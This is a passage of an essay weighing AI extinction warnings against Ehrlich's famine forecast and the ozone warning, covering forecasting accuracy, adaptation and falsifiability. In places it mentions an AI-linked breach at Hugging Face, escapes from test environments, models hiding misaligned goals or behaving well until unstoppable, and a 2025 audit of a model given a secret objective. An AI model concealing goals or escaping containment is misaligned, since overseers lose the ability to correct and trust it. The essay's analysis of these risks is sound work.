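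Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to progress more slowly than it has. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted in 2021 that "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. In 2022 they predicted 2037, and in 2023 they predicted 2033. Those dates can't yet be judged right or wrong, because it is generally agreed that such AI has not arrived, but forecasters who kept revising in the same direction were reacting too slowly. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction tournaments, made a clearer mistake. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and AI achieved it in July 2025.

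Todd's scoring of AI forecasts supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Industry insiders have lately been more accurate than outsiders, at least on the speed of progress, which undermines the claim in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

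In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) links today's AI forecasters to Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*, but says that scenarios such as *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and are therefore "design documents, not forecasts". Companies with trillions of dollars are carrying them out. If so, the forecasters deserve less credit for their accuracy. But this also makes their forecasts more likely to come true than the famine predictions of the 1970s, which people were working to prevent.

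The claim that very capable AI may come soon is better supported now than when the critics began writing. In 2023 Pessimists Archive doubted that a system smarter than people was "anywhere close to being built". By June 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code the company merged.

The weak step comes afterwards. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the 2025 book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A rough calculation shows how much rests on them:

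*P*(extinction) = *P*(superhuman AI) × *P*(its goals conflict with ours) × *P*(it kills everyone)

where each probability assumes the steps before it. Suppose, only as an example, that the last two are 30 percent each. If good forecasting persuades someone to raise the chance of superhuman AI within a decade from 50 to 90 percent, the total goes from 4.5 to 8.1 percent. If the last two are 5 percent each, the total is about 0.2 percent even with the higher figure, and if they are 95 percent each, it is 81. Evidence about speed can hardly choose between those answers. It matters indirectly, since faster progress leaves less time to get the goals right, but it does not show that safety research will fail.

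### Adaptation

Ehrlich's forecast failed mostly because farmers planted better wheat and women had fewer children. Miron sees this as part of a general pattern in which people overestimate harms and "underestimate adaptation". The journalist Gregg Easterbrook argues that Musk, who now expects births to fall until civilisation collapses, is making the same error as Ehrlich, which Posner called naïve extrapolation.

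The forces that corrected Ehrlich's trend were already at work in 1968. Norman Borlaug, for example, had been breeding wheat in Mexico since 1944. These forces also had decades to act, and prices helped them.

With AI, by contrast, prices mostly discourage slowing down. Customers pay for more capable systems, so a company that slows down loses business to one that does not. This is why the July signatories went to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive who has long advocated speed, said after the Hugging Face breach that companies might have to pace development so society has time to "harden".

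The market corrects failures that customers can see. A company cannot sell an assistant that ignores instructions, and the breach is a fair example of adaptation. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without help, and OpenAI paused its training and isolated the research model. But correction after a failure works only if people survive the failure and notice it. Market pressure would not correct a system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

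Ehrlich underestimated technology, as do people who think AI will soon stop improving. He also underestimated how well people solve problems once they try, and those who think alignment is hopeless may be making the same mistake. Even Borlaug expected his remedy only to buy time. Hubinger, who works on alignment, says that Anthropic has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. His testimony should be taken seriously, but *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as showing that experts on a danger tend to overestimate it.

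### Ozone, famine and AI

Jonas defended alarmists by arguing that a warning can look false because people heeded it, and the ozone warning of 1974 is the best example. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release ozone-destroying chlorine high in the atmosphere. Landau-Taylor credits the replacement of these gases to "the normal operation of industry", though he mentions in the same passage that most wealthy countries imposed the pollution controls of the 1970s by law. Industry did invent the substitutes, but DuPont, the largest manufacturer, resisted controls for years, and the phase-out took a treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty and found about two-thirds of the ozone layer gone by 2065.

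The millennium bug, also often cited as a false alarm, is harder to judge. Programmers spent a long time fixing software that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But little went wrong in countries that had done much less, such as Italy, so some of the work was probably unnecessary. Crediting a warning with preventing a disaster requires evidence, like the ozone measurements and the simulation, that the danger was real and that the remedy reduced it.

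| | Famine, 1968 | Ozone loss, 1974 | Extinction by AI, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Births outrun harvests | Chlorine destroys ozone | Machines more capable than people pursue conflicting goals |
| Dates | The 1970s | Gradual, over decades | From within a year to no date at all |
| Certainty | Complete | Conditional on further emissions | From about 10 percent to near certainty |
| Who warned | Two biologists, neither a crop scientist | Chemists who studied the reaction | Many of the people building the systems, and outside researchers |
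| Corrective forces | Prices, falling birth rates and crop research, all under way | No price on ozone; substitutes and a treaty | Safety research and proposed laws; prices reward speed |
| What observers later saw | No famine on that scale by 1980 | A hole over Antarctica, reported in 1985, then slow recovery | By late 2026, faster progress than most expected, escapes from test environments, and no mass deaths |

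The AI warnings resemble the ozone warning in who is giving them and in that no price exists that would correct the problem. They resemble Ehrlich's forecast in that some of the people giving them rule out a remedy in advance. The evidence for their mechanism is weaker than in either earlier case, because famines had happened many times and chemists could watch chlorine destroy ozone in a laboratory, whereas nobody has seen a machine that surpasses people at everything, let alone what it would do.

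### What would count against the AI warnings

Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich's, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before someone who predicted its end admits that his reason was wrong. Pessimists Archive puts the question to Yudkowsky and predicts that he will never answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Szilard knew in 1939 that an atomic bomb was coming but could not have said when. That is a reasonable defense of not giving a date, but a warning without a date must be open to being proved wrong in some other way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers no theory that data could refute. Strictly, it does, since a superintelligence built by present methods that left people alive would disprove the claim in its title. But that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one.

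Some evidence about the AI warnings could come before any catastrophe. If AI progress stalled for several years despite many times more money and computing power, the claim that the danger is near would lose its best support. The claim that AI systems will acquire goals that conflict with ours is harder to check, because good behaviour could mean either that the goals are good or that the system is hiding them. Researchers have begun to address this by training a model to have a secret objective and asking separate teams to find it. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2025, three of four teams succeeded. If such teams kept succeeding as models became more capable than the people examining them, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, while frequent failure would support them.

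The passing of time counts too, though slowly. Suppose that someone is undecided between Shlegeris's 20 percent for the coming year and a figure of 1 percent. After an uneventful year, the probability that he was right falls from 50 percent to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 45 percent

Five such years in a row, with the warning renewed each time, would bring it down to about 26. It would be wrong to say next winter that the world's survival has refuted him, but anyone who renews the warning year after year should expect to lose credibility.

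Forecasters differ in how willing they are to admit error. Ehrlich said in 2023 that he had made some mistakes "but no basic ones". According to Breakthrough Journal, a paper he co-wrote, published the week he died, argued that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, by contrast, publish the forecasts they got wrong. The next AI warnings come due soon. Shlegeris's year ends in November 2027. Yudkowsky once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and most of them will start around 2028. Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade, and Hubinger's to 2036.
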